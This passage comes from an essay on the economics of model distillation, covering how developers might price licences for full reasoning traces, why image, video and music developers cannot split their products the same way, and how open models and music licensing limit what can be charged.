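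OpenAI's experiment gives a rough idea of what such a licence might be worth. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 27% lower on ExploitBench than the one trained on full traces. If the text copier's copy also earned 27% less, the copier would pay up to about $13 million for the full traces, and perhaps $5 million more to avoid the risk of being caught. This is several times what the plan for heavy users could bring in.

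The licence would be worth less in subjects where reinforcement learning makes up for missing traces, or where a free model shows its reasoning, as R1 does. Competition also limits the whole menu. Bergemann and colleagues extend their analysis to a market in which a leading closed model faces open ones, and find that competition changes how many customers buy and how much each gets. Some honest customers also want full traces, to check what their agents are doing, and would have to pay a price meant for copiers or make do with summaries.

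### Finished works

A developer of an image, music or video model can't divide its product in the same way, because the customer buys the finished picture, song or video, which is also what the copier wants. A music company could charge extra for each song's separate instrument tracks, but a producer who wants to remix the song needs those tracks as much as a copier does.

The amount a customer buys is a better sign of copying with video than with text. A programmer's agents may send thousands of requests a day, but a film-maker seldom needs 100,000 clips. A video developer could offer small plans for ordinary work and negotiate a separate contract, including training rights, with anyone who wants more. A large advertising platform might have a legitimate reason to order that many clips, but such customers are few enough for the developer to deal with individually. Someone who wants 1,000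 pictures in one style could still get them without a separate contract.

Free outputs, such as the edits that Wang and colleagues published, also limit what the developer can charge for training rights. Google Cloud's distillation service accepts only text, so image and video developers have no equivalent.

Black Forest Labs, an image developer, has its own clause against distillation but also signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in support of open models. The letter calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction instead of broad restrictions on training techniques. Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's firm, signed it too.

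Free-riding could hurt music developers more than other model developers. Udio and Suno have agreed to licences with record companies, and a rival that trains on songs their models generate can avoid paying for similar licences. The copier's advantage grows with the amount the original developer pays musicians. Udio could try to recover some of that money by selling training rights, but it would probably need the record companies' consent, and they might prefer to sell the copier a licence themselves.
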